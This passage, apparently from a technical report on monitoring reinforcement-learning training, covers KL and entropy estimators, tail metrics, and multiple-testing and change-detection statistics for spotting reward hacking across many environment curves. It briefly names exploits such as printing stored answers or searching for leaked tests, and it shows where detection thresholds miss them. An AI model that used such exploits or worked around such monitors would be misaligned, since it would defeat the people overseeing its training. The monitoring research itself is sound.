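Policy KL normally grows during training, since the model starts as a copy of the reference and moves away from it. Calculating it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training libraries estimate it from the tokens the model generated. For each such token, let x be the probability under the reference model divided by the probability under the trained model. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates, each averaged over samples:

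k1 = −log x

k2 = (log x)²/2

k3 = x − 1 − log x

The first is the earlier log-ratio. It has no bias, but individual values can be negative and mostly cancel out when the models are close. The second is never negative, and its bias is small as long as the models are similar. The third adds x − 1 to the first. This term averages to zero over the trained model's samples, so it adds no bias, and it offsets much of the noise. Schulman tested all three on pairs of bell curves. The table gives the bias and standard deviation of a single sample as multiples of the true KL.

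| Estimate | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the true KL is 0.005, estimating it to within 10% takes about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. On these numbers k3 is the best choice, and Schulman calls it strictly better than k2.

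KL estimates can behave much worse for language models than for bell curves. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts with 4,000 responses each and estimated KL over whole responses. The true KL was about 6.76. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. The average of k3 was also too low, at 6.28, which they attribute to numerical instability. k3 did worse because of rare negative reviews that were likely under the original model but not under the fine-tuned one. For these reviews x is enormous, and k3 contains x itself, while k1 contains only its logarithm.

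Most libraries apply k3 to single tokens, where x stays smaller, but the same mechanism can dominate one environment's curve. Suppose rollouts average 2,000 tokens, so an environment in the worked example supplies about 43,600 tokens per step. If the model samples a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference gave 0.5, then x is 500 and k3 is about 493. This token adds 0.011 to the environment's average, more than twice a true KL of 0.005, but less than 0.0001 to the run average over 6.4 million tokens.

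Amini and colleagues propose an estimate that avoids this. At each position it calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, so the result doesn't depend on which token the model sampled there. The unlikely token counts only in proportion to its probability of 0.001. In their test, the standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1, the same reduction as doubling the number of responses. The method needs both models' full distributions, which many training programs do not keep, and it cannot remove the noise from having only one or two tasks in a step.

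That noise is large because reinforcement learning changes few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. The next-token distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Most of an environment's 43,600 tokens therefore add almost nothing to its policy KL, and perhaps a thousand tokens, in about 22 rollouts, determine its value. In an earlier part of *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) notes that a sudden KL spike often comes from a batch that the trained model handles very differently from the reference. When a step contains only one or two tasks from an environment, one unusual task is enough to cause such a spike.

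Asynchronous training adds another error. According to PyTorch's manual page for one implementation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only for tokens drawn from the model whose probabilities enter the formula. On other tokens, such as those in rollouts that began under older weights, k3 is still a nonnegative measure of difference, but it doesn't estimate either version of the KL. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. Without the correction, an environment with long rollouts can show a different policy KL from one with short rollouts, even if the model has moved equally far in both.

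An estimate that suits training may also be a poor one to plot. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher model, notes that k3 gives an unbiased value but a biased gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights), while k2 gives a biased value but an unbiased gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that k3's gradient is biased in a toy model of binary sequences. A team that switches its penalty from k3 to k2 for this reason may shift its policy KL curve without any change in the model.

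When the KL penalty is zero, as in Nemotron 3 Super, a library such as Hugging Face's doesn't log policy KL. The team could still measure it, for monitoring only, by running the reference model over a sample of finished rollouts. One or two rollouts from each group would give most of the precision of all 16, because the noise depends mainly on the number of tasks.

### Entropy and response length

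An environment's entropy can be averaged over tokens or over rollouts. Token averaging adds up the entropy at every position and divides by the total number of tokens, so long rollouts count more. Sequence averaging takes the mean within each rollout and then the mean of those means. Suppose one rollout has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1.0, and another has 1,900 tokens with an average of 0.2. The token average is 0.24 and the sequence average is 0.6. Policy KL can also be averaged either way. For example, *KDRL* averages over all tokens in a group, while the standard GRPO objective averages within each rollout first.

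Response length affects both averages. If every response contains 50 tokens with an entropy of 2 and the model is certain about the rest, the average entropy is 0.1 for responses of 1,000 tokens and 0.05 for responses of 2,000. The average halves even though the model is just as uncertain at those 50 tokens. Policy KL has a similar problem. *Sparse but Critical* found that the differences from the original model concentrate at the start of a response and, to a lesser degree, at the end, so a longer middle lowers the average.

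Exploits often also change response length. A program that prints a stored answer is shorter than a real solution, while a search for leaked tests can take many extra tool calls. A falling entropy curve could therefore mean that the model has settled on one exploit, or that it now writes longer proofs. Plotting length alongside entropy, or comparing only rollouts of similar length, helps distinguish the two. A team should also count rollouts that hit the length limit, because truncation removes the end of a response and often its reward too.

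Whether entropy normally rises or falls depends on the training settings. Many algorithms limit how much an update can raise a token's probability relative to the older model. *Sparse but Critical* associates a limit of 0.2 with collapsing entropy and a looser limit of 0.28 with steadily increasing entropy. An entropy forecast based on a run with one limit would be wrong for a run with the other.

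An entropy estimate is less precise than its token count suggests. Tokens in the same rollout share a task and a line of reasoning, so their entropies correlate. With 2,000 tokens per rollout and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 101, so an environment's 43,600 tokens give about the same precision as 430 independent ones. Correlation between rollouts of the same task reduces this effective number further.

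### Rare tokens and tool calls

Most tokens hardly change, so some teams watch the ones that change most. The training library twinkle-kit logs the largest KL of any token in a step and can list the tokens with the highest values, so an engineer can go straight to the unusual passage.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a small experiment with this kind of metric, in which an open-weight language model was trained to use tools over many turns. The experiment measured the absolute log-ratio between the trained and the reference model's probabilities for each token. It tracked the 95th percentile of this ratio, the value that 5% of tokens exceed, separately for text written before any tool call and text written after one. The percentile grew steadily over training in text written after a tool call, but stayed stable or fell in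 the earlier text. Loss, reward and entropy stayed stable throughout. Constraining what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

According to Microsoft, tool results put the model in situations the reference model rarely encounters. The reference model then gives low probabilities to the trained model's choices, which makes the ratios extreme and the weight updates noisy. The experiment supports splitting metrics by context, because the averages did not show the change. It is weaker evidence that tail metrics reveal exploits, because Microsoft presents the growth as a cause of instability late in training and discusses reward hacking as a different kind of failure. Microsoft also describes the experiment as short, small and designed for clarity rather than statistical power, and does not claim that tails always move first.

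A tail metric needs a suitable percentile. If 98% of positions are almost unchanged, the 95th percentile falls among the unchanged tokens and may miss a large shift in the rest. Higher percentiles depend on fewer tokens. The maximum also depends on the amount of data. If one token in 100,000 is extreme, an environment with 43,600 tokens has a 35% chance of producing at least one in a step, and doubling its data raises the chance to 58%. An environment that receives more groups or writes longer responses will therefore show higher maxima even if the model has not changed.

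### A test of simple signals in image generation

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple statistics reveal reward hacking. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, on four reward models at once. Two, CLIP and ICT, score how well an image matches its prompt, and the other two, HPS and HP, predict human preferences. The statistics were the mean reward, its standard deviation, and a KL divergence from a reference distribution. They report this KL separately for each reward, so it differs from a language model's policy KL, which has a single value regardless of the number of rewards.

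One test compared three prompts at step 300, after hacking had begun, with 50 images per prompt. The mean CLIP score ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 across the prompts, and the KL for CLIP was 13.2 for one prompt and 4.9 for another. Ba and colleagues conclude that such statistics are too unstable to serve as a detector, because each training step draws different prompts. The same applies to a language model environment that supplies one or two tasks per step, although averaging over many steps would reduce the problem.

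The other test followed a single prompt from step 100 to step 500, again with 50 images each time. Human experts dated the hacking of HPS to step 200. Neither the mean nor the standard deviation showed a clear break there, and the mean HPS score fell slightly, from 0.256 to 0.253. The KL for HPS jumped from 9.2 to 20.0 at step 200, but it also rose from 5.5 to 19.4 for CLIP and more than doubled for ICT and HP, so the jump did not show which reward the generator was exploiting. At step 300 all four KL values were back near or below their level at step 100, although the hacking continued.

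This result comes from one prompt and has no error bars, so the size of the jump means little. Not knowing which reward was exploited is also less of a problem when each environment has its own rollouts, because a spike can then be traced to its environment, but it remains a problem if that environment's reward combines several parts. The later drop in the KL is more worrying for monitoring, since an alarm that requires a lasting rise could miss a signal like this one.

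### Correlation between successive steps

The standard errors for averages over many steps assume that the readings are independent. Successive readings often resemble each other, for instance because a difficulty curriculum puts similar tasks in neighbouring steps, or because the model's skill drifts slowly around its trend. Suppose each deviation from the baseline has a correlation φ with the next one, φ² with the one after that, and so on. Over many steps, the variance of the average is then larger than for independent readings by a factor of about

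(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5 the factor is 3, or 2.8 for an average of exactly 20 steps. Twenty readings are then worth about seven independent ones, and the standard error in the worked example is 0.12 instead of 0.07. A team that uses 0.07 and aims for a 5% chance of a false alarm actually gets about 16%.

Even when neighbouring steps are only weakly correlated, an average over many steps can be much less precise than sampling noise alone would suggest. In the worked example, sampling noise dominates each reading. If the environment's true pass rate also varies slowly with a standard deviation of 0.05, neighbouring readings have a correlation of only about 0.02, which an engineer would hardly notice. But averaging reduces only the sampling noise and leaves the slow variation, so longer averages eventually stop helping. Over 100 steps, sampling noise alone gives a standard error of 0.031,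 and slow variation that lasts the whole window raises it to 0.059.

Smoothing also creates correlation. Microsoft AI plots benchmark scores as averages over three adjacent checkpoints, which makes the curve easier to read but means that neighbouring points share two of their three checkpoints. Error bars calculated from the scatter of the smoothed points, as if they were independent, would be too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Tests should use the unsmoothed readings. A team can check for the slower kind of correlation by removing the trend, averaging the readings in blocks of 20 steps, and comparing the scatter between blocks with the scatter expected from independent readings. A 200-step run has only ten blocks, so the check is more reliable when pooled over many similar environments.

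### Real changes that are not exploits

Even a perfect statistical test flags changes that have nothing to do with an exploit, such as a shift in reward after a grader is repaired. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) examined rollouts from environments with faulty graders. Some graders rewarded leaked answers or lacked necessary checks, while others rejected correct solutions because of a wrong reference answer or an inconsistent test. Repairing a grader that is too lenient lowers the reward curve, and repairing one that is too strict raises it. If a grader wrongly rejects a fifth of correct solutions and the pass rate is 0.4, repairing the grader immediately raises the pass rate to 0.5.

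Changes in the training data have similar effects. Besides using three data blends in its main stage, NVIDIA raised the maximum sequence length during training from 49,152 to 65,536 tokens, so some rollouts that would have been cut off could finish. It also rewarded short answers on 2% of prompts early on and on 1% later, when it dropped competitive coding from that subset. Each of these changes can shift reward, entropy and length in the affected environments on the same day. The team knows when it made each change, so it can mark the date on the curves and start a new baseline there.

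Technical failures are harder to date. If crashed sessions count as zero and an outage crashes a fifth of an environment's sessions, a pass rate of 0.5 appears as 0.4. When the outage ends, the pass rate seems to jump by 0.1. Zarov and colleagues counted the sessions they lost to such errors in audits every one to three days. They also looked for sessions with more than one final result, results that arrived after a session had ended, and rewards that were not finite numbers. Plotting lost sessions for each environment would explain many misleading changes in reward. Leaving lost sessions out of the reward average does not fully solve the problem, because harder tasks may run longer and crash more often.

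A genuine jump in skill is the most difficult case because it raises the reward just as an exploit does. In the first formal verification run, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430, when the training reward was only 0.013 higher, so the model had learned something that carried over to new tasks. Over the next 70 steps, the training reward climbed from 0.595 to 0.752 while the held-out reward slipped to 0.539. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports a milder divergence from training on 1,516 environments, where the evaluation pass rate stopped improving after about 40 steps while the training reward kept rising.

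A gap between training and held-out reward therefore shows that the latest gains do not transfer, but overfitting to the training tasks can cause a gap without any exploit. The absence of a gap does not rule out an exploit either. If the held-out tasks use the same defective grader, an exploit raises both curves, as real skill would.

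## Judging hundreds of curves at one training step

Even with a good baseline for every curve, some curves will look unusual by chance. In the worked example, checking each curve once means running 441 tests. If nothing relevant has changed, a 5% threshold produces an average of 0.05 × 441, or about 22, false alarms. A limit of three standard errors in the suspicious direction reduces this to about 0.6, because only 0.135% of normally distributed readings fall that far out on one side.

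Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, define three ways to measure such errors when many data streams can each raise an alarm. One is the expected number of false alarms, which is the figure just calculated. Another is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. If the 441 tests are independent, it is practically 1 at the 5% threshold and still 45% at the three-standard-error limit. The last is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among the flags. With R flags, of which V are false, it is

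FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The maximum in the denominator means that a look with no flags counts as a share of 0.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error α by the number of tests K and flags every curve whose p-value is at most α/K. Each unchanged curve then has at most an α/K chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most α, even if the curves are correlated. For 441 tests and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.000113, or 3.69 standard errors. For the 147 reward curves alone, it is 0.00034, or 3.40 standard errors.

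Adding metrics therefore makes an exploit harder to detect from its reward curve. The exploit that adds 0.2 shifts the difference between two 20-step averages by about two standard errors, so its reward curve has an 8% chance of crossing the threshold for 147 tests and less than a 5% chance of crossing the threshold for 441. Adding policy KL and entropy makes the monitor worse unless they reveal some exploits that reward misses.

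Holm's method gives the same guarantee and flags at least as many curves. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and flags only the curves before that point. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose K₀ of the curves are unchanged. When the method reaches the first of these, it has flagged at most K − K₀ curves, so the limit is at most α/K₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the K₀ unchanged curves to have a p-value at or below α/K₀, which has a probability of at most α.

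The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), introduced in 1995, limits the FDR instead. It also sorts the p-values, but compares the k-th smallest with kα/K. It then finds the largest k for which the p-value is within this limit and flags the k curves with the smallest p-values. A threshold t produces at most Kt false alarms on average, so if R curves have p-values below t, the false share is roughly Kt/R. BH chooses the largest R that keeps this estimate at or below α.

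The table applies all three methods at α = 0.05 to an invented list of p-values for ten environments.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | BH limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | all three |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | all three |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Holm, BH |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | BH |
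| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | BH |
| 6 | 0.0390 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | none |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

Without correction, an engineer would investigate six environments. Bonferroni flags two, Holm three and BH five. BH includes the fourth environment even though its p-value of 0.0210 is above its limit of 0.020, because the fifth environment's p-value is within its own limit.

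With 147 environments, Holm gains almost nothing over Bonferroni, since the first flag only raises the next p-value limit from 0.05/147 to 0.05/146. BH gains more when more curves have changed. If ten environments have exploits at the same time, BH flags all ten once each has a p-value of 0.0034 or less, which corresponds to 2.71 standard errors. For a lone exploit on one reward curve, BH requires 3.40 standard errors, the same as Bonferroni. If the team tests all 441 curves and the exploit moves all three metrics of its environment, BH flags the three once each passes 3.40 standard errors, while Bonferroni requires 3.69.

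A team that prefers a fixed limit can set the limit first and then estimate the FDR. In *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap*, Fan, Hall and Yao describe analyses that flag every gene below a fixed p-value, then estimate the FDR by dividing the expected number of false alarms by the number of flags. In their simulations, this selected nearly the same genes as BH. On a dashboard with 441 curves and a limit of three standard errors, the expected number of false alarms is 0.6, so six flags would give an estimated FDR of 10%.

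### What an engineer can expect from each guarantee

If an engineer investigates every curve flagged at one training step, Bonferroni or Holm at 5% limits the chance of investigating any false flag to at most 5%. BH at 5% limits the expected share of investigations spent on false flags to at most 5%. When no curve has changed, every flag is false, so the FDR equals the probability of raising any flag, and BH gives the same protection as Bonferroni.

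When flags are rare, BH can keep the FDR within 5% even though most of the flags an engineer sees are false. Suppose a team looks once at each of 100 runs, five of which contain an exploit that shifts one reward curve by two standard errors. False alarms occur in about five runs. The monitor detects each exploit with probability 8%, so it raises 0.4 real flags on average. More than nine flags in ten are false, although the FDR is within 5% at every look. The FDR stays low because it averages the share of false flags over all looks, including the many with no flags.

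Whether to use a strict threshold depends on how bad a missed exploit is compared with a wasted investigation. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, the same exploit has a 64% chance of raising a flag, but the other 146 reward curves add about seven false alarms. Compared with the Bonferroni threshold, the uncorrected one catches an average of 0.56 more exploits per affected run and leads to about 7.3 more wasted investigations. If every run contains such an exploit, the uncorrected threshold is better when missing one is worse than 13 wasted investigations. If only one run in 20 contains an exploit, missing it must be worse than about 260 wasted investigations, because the false alarms occur in all 20 runs.

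The first figure is probably closer to the truth for a broad run, since Zarov and colleagues found answer leaks in 60 environments. If each investigation means reading a few rollouts for half an hour, 13 investigations take less than a day. Repeating part of a large training run takes far more resources. It is therefore sensible to use a loose threshold to choose which rollouts someone reads, and the corrected threshold for actions such as pausing the run. These figures are for a single check, and checking at every step multiplies the false alarms.

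Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, control both the FDR and the false nondiscovery rate, which is the expected share of unflagged curves that have really changed. The second rate suits their main example, clinical trials with a few dozen outcomes, better than a search for rare exploits. If exactly one of 147 environments has an exploit, a monitor that never raises a flag has a false nondiscovery rate of only 1/147, or 0.7%. A team would learn more from the chance of catching an exploit of a stated size.

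### Curves that move together

All the environments train one set of weights, so an update can move many curves at once. This matters for BH because its guarantee, unlike those of Bonferroni and Holm, depends on how the tests are related. BH keeps the FDR at or below α if the tests are independent or meet a condition called positive regression dependence. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains this condition roughly as requiring that a small p-value on an unchanged curve not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. For one-sided tests on normally distributed data, *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022) states that the condition holds exactly when the test on each unchanged curve has a correlation of zero or more with every other test.

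Sampling noise mostly meets this condition. Once the weights are fixed, different environments use different tasks and rollouts, so their noise is independent. The three metrics of one environment share rollouts, so the sign of their correlation matters. An easy task tends to raise reward and lower entropy, which makes both tests more likely to flag a change. An unusual, difficult task can cause a spike in policy KL and a low reward, which makes a test for rising KL and a test for rising reward negatively correlated. But pairs from the same environment make up less than half a percent of all pairs among the 441 curves.

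Shared movement of the true pass rates is a bigger problem. Suppose better formatting raises every environment's pass rate by 0.05. This moves each reward curve up by half a standard error in the comparison of 20-step averages. The expected number of flags at the 5% threshold grows from about 7 to 19, and the chance of any flag at the Bonferroni threshold grows from 5% to about 24%. No correction for multiple testing prevents this, because they all assume that each p-value is accurate on its own, so the baseline has to account for the shared rise.

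Subtracting the run average makes the curves slightly dependent, since deviations from an average must add up to zero. If the noise is independent and equal across K environments, any two deviations have a correlation of −1/(K − 1), or −0.007 for 147 environments. This negative correlation violates the condition for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), but this has little effect when no curve has changed. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) proves that BH at 5% then flags at least one curve with probability at most 0.05147, for any number of tests without positive correlations.

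The distortion is larger when many environments really change. If half of them improve by 0.2, the run average rises by 0.1 and the other half seem to fall by 0.1, about one standard error in the 20-step comparison. An exploit that raises one of the unchanged environments by 0.2 would appear to raise it by only 0.1. Shared updates also affect environments unequally. For example, better tool use raises the curves of environments with tools but not those of plain arithmetic. Subtracting the average of similar environments works better in this case. In a family of ten, an exploit in one environment appears a tenth smaller than it is, and the correlation between any two environments' deviations is −1/9.

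Curves that respond in opposite directions to the same update are also the hardest case for BH in theory. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows that BH can fail for two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed data. Statisticians had widely believed for about twenty years that BH would control the FDR for such tests, whatever the correlations. GPT-5.6 Pro found the paper's counterexample in about 90 minutes. In it, 96% of the tests have no real change and move with a common factor, while the other 4% have a real change and move against it. When BH is set to hold the FDR at 1%, the actual FDR exceeds 1.04%.

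Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases of the same kind, where the FDR at a nominal 5% can reach about 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. A training run could resemble the one-sided case if updates that weaken honest problem-solving also made exploits more frequent. But a team that expects 5% of its investigations to be wasted and gets 8% has lost very little, and its standard error estimates are probably less accurate than that.

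### The cost of a guarantee under any dependence

A team can insist on a guarantee that holds however the curves are related. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction (BY) provides one by running BH at a stricter level, α divided by

ℓ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

This sum grows roughly as the logarithm of K. It is 5.57 for 147 tests and 6.67 for 441, so dividing by it lowers a nominal 5% level to 0.9% or 0.75%, respectively. For only one of the 147 reward curves to be flagged, its rise must reach 3.84 standard errors instead of 3.40, which increases the smallest detectable rise between two 20-step averages from 0.34 to 0.38.

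On the ten invented p-values, BY flags only the first, while Bonferroni flags more. This is typical when few curves have changed, because BY's k-th limit, kα/(Kℓ), exceeds Bonferroni's α/K only if k is greater than ℓ. With 147 tests, BY can therefore flag a curve that Bonferroni misses only if it flags at least six in total. Bonferroni, like BY, works under any dependence, and it controls a stricter error, so BY is a poor choice for finding isolated exploits.

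The correction also guards against unlikely situations. In *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, Shang and Guo (2026) write that the distributions that need the full logarithmic factor are far from bell curves, and that BH rarely performs so badly in practice. The limit they prove on the FDR does not grow with the number of tests, but it requires correlations to fade with distance along a list, and environments have no natural order. Chi and colleagues have rarely seen BY used, because it detects so much less than BH. Their own bound on BH's FDR applies when the unchanged tests are negatively dependent, however they relate to the changed ones. For 441 tests at a nominal 5%, it limits the FDR to 31%, barely better than the 33% that holds without any assumptions.

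### E-values and the e-BH rule

E-values avoid the question of dependence by measuring evidence differently. An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the curve is unchanged. It resembles the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis that nothing has happened. A payoff of 100 is strong evidence, because a bet with no expected profit pays that much at most one time in a hundred. The ratio of the data's probability under a specific change to its probability under no change is an e-value. For a reading z standard errors above the baseline, and a suspected rise of δ standard errors, this likelihood ratio is

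e = exp(δz − δ²/2)

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, a version of BH that uses e-values. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at least K/(kα), and flags the first k curves. If e-BH flags R curves, each has an e-value e of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. The false share of the flags is the sum of 1/R over the flagged curves that are unchanged, so it is at most the sum of αe/K over all K₀ unchanged curves. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share, which is the FDR, is at most αK₀/K. The proof doesn't require independence, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whatever the correlations.

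Using e-BH also reduces sensitivity. Flagging only one of 147 curves at α = 0.05 requires an e-value of 147/0.05, or 2,940. If the team bets on a rise of two standard errors, the reading must be 5.0 standard errors above the baseline to reach that e-value, compared with 3.40 for Bonferroni. Even the best bet for reaching it, on a rise of four standard errors, needs a reading of 4.0. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often much lower than its target, which reduces its power. If the team knows how the e-values are distributed when nothing has changed, it can multiply them by a boosting factor, which Wang and Ramdas put at 1.3 to 10 in simple settings. A factor of 10 would lower the required reading for the two-standard-error bet from 5.0 to 3.8.

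E-values are more attractive for combining the three metrics of one environment. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, however closely they are related, whereas an average of p-values needs a further correction to be valid. Suppose an environment has e-values of 5,000 for reward, 3,800 for policy KL and 200 for entropy. Among 441 separate tests, a single flag needs an e-value of 8,820 and two flags need 4,410 each, so this environment raises none on its own. Its average of 3,000 passes the 2,940 needed for a single flag among 147 tests. Averaging doesn't make a single flag harder to raise when only one metric moves, because an e-value of 8,820 for that metric gives an average of 2,940 even if the other two are zero.

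### Small samples and strict thresholds

The thresholds so far assume that p-values are accurate in the far tail of the distribution, where they are least reliable for small samples. At a 5% pass rate, one-group readings exceed three standard errors in 3.5% of steps. If every environment had that pass rate, the three-standard-error limit would produce about five false alarms per step on the reward curves alone, instead of 0.2.

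Estimating the standard error from the same few observations makes the problem worse. Fan and colleagues give the example of six observations whose average is 6.7 estimated standard errors from zero. Normal tables give a two-sided p-value of 0.00000000002, while Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in the standard error, gives 0.00112. The normal p-value would pass any threshold in this section, but the t p-value is ten times too large for the Bonferroni threshold with 441 tests. In their simulations with skewed data, normal tables were too inaccurate to be useful. Resampling the data worked better than the t distribution with 20 or 50 observations per test. With six, the t distribution worked best but still performed poorly.

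Another option is to pool readings from all the environments. If suitably standardised readings have the same distribution everywhere, an engineer can count how often past readings were as extreme as the new one. But the Bonferroni threshold for 147 tests is 1 in 2,940, and 20 steps of 147 environments provide only 2,940 readings. Only one of those should lie beyond the threshold, which is too few to estimate where the threshold is. All 200 steps would provide about ten such readings, but only once the run had ended.

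A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its p-value is the fraction of possible ways to label the groups "earlier" and "recent" that make the recent ones look at least as good as they actually do. In the worked example, 20 steps provide about 27 earlier groups for one environment. With one recent group, there are only 28 possible labellings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/28, or 0.036, which is far above 0.00034. With three recent groups, there are 4,060 labellings, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.00025, which is just below 0.00034.

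In practice, ties keep the p-value from getting that low. Suppose an exploit suddenly makes every rollout in the environment pass. At a pass rate of 0.5, about 14% of ordinary groups also have 16 passes out of 16, so about four of the 27 earlier groups already have perfect scores. With the three recent groups, that makes seven, and 35 of the 4,060 labellings put three perfect groups in the recent set. The p-value is therefore 0.0086, about 25 times the threshold, even though the recent groups have the highest possible scores. The environment needs six recent groups to reach 0.0002 and fall below the threshold, which takes four to five steps. If the team also tests policy KL and entropy, the environment needs seven recent groups. The test also assumes that the earlier groups are interchangeable with the recent ones when nothing has happened, and steady learning over those 20 steps would violate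 this.

The wait is a little shorter if the team knows from similar environments that 14% of ordinary groups are perfect. Five perfect groups in a row then have a probability of 0.00005, so five are enough. The wait is longer if the team assumes only that the environment's mean reward without an exploit is at most 0.5. In that case, a group's mean reward divided by 0.5 is an e-value, whatever the distribution of scores. Each perfect group doubles the evidence, provided the bound on the mean holds at every step regardless of earlier results. Twelve perfect groups, which take about nine steps, give 4,096, the first value above 2,940.

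## Checking the curves again at every step

One check of all 441 curves at a limit of three standard errors produces about 0.6 false alarms. Repeating the check at each of the 200 steps in the worked example gives 88,200 tests and about 119 false alarms. Investigating them would take an engineer about 60 hours, at half an hour each.

### Looking until something appears

Correcting each step's tests for the number of curves doesn't solve this problem. Bonferroni at 5% limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% at any step that the team picks in advance. But a team that watches a dashboard keeps looking until a curve crosses the limit, then acts. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks raises a false alarm can be as high as

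1 − 0.95ⁿ

Comparing two neighbouring 20-step averages uses 40 steps of data, so a 200-step run fits five comparisons that share no data. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. With an independent check at every step, it would be over 99.99%. Sliding the two windows forward one step at a time gives a chance in between. The 5% rate still holds for any single step, but picking a step because it raised an alarm means picking a moment when the noise was unusually large.

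The team could apply Bonferroni to all 88,200 tests at once, which is valid however often anyone checks the curves. This raises the threshold to 4.87 standard errors. The exploit that adds 0.2 shifts the 20-step comparison by about two standard errors, so any one check has about a 0.2% chance of detecting it. This method wastes evidence because it tests each reading or window separately. An exploit that persists affects every later reading, and a better method adds up those effects.

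### Charts that accumulate evidence

Factories have faced this problem since the 1920s, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) recount in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a review of methods for spotting changes in incoming data. Shewhart's quality control charts raise an alarm when the latest reading falls outside fixed limits. Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, published in 1954, also uses earlier readings.

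The usual measure of false alarms in this field is the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. For one curve with a three-standard-error limit on each new reading, it is 1/0.00135, or about 741 steps. For 441 independent curves monitored together, it is 2.2 steps. A training run shorter than the average run length can still produce a false alarm. The single curve has a 24% chance of one within 200 steps.

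CUSUM builds on the likelihood ratio from the previous section, Lₜ = exp(δz − δ²/2), where z is the reading at step t and δ the suspected rise, both in standard errors. CUSUM adds up its logarithm and returns to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log Lₜ), starting from W₀ = 0

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic works with the ratios themselves:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ, starting from R₀ = 0

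The table shows both over six invented readings, with δ = 1, so log Lₜ is z − 0.5. The environment changes after the third step.

| Step | Reading z | log L | Plain sum of log L | CUSUM, W | Shiryaev-Roberts, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 18.1 |
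| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 94.6 |

The plain sum reaches only 1.8 because it includes the low readings from before the change. If the change came after 150 steps, those readings would lower the sum far more. CUSUM avoids this by using only the starting point that gives the highest sum, which here is step 3 or 4, with a sum of 3.5. Shiryaev-Roberts adds the evidence for every possible starting point, which gives 94.6 at step 6. Steps 3 and 4 each contribute exp(3.5), or 33.1, and the other four starting points contribute the rest.

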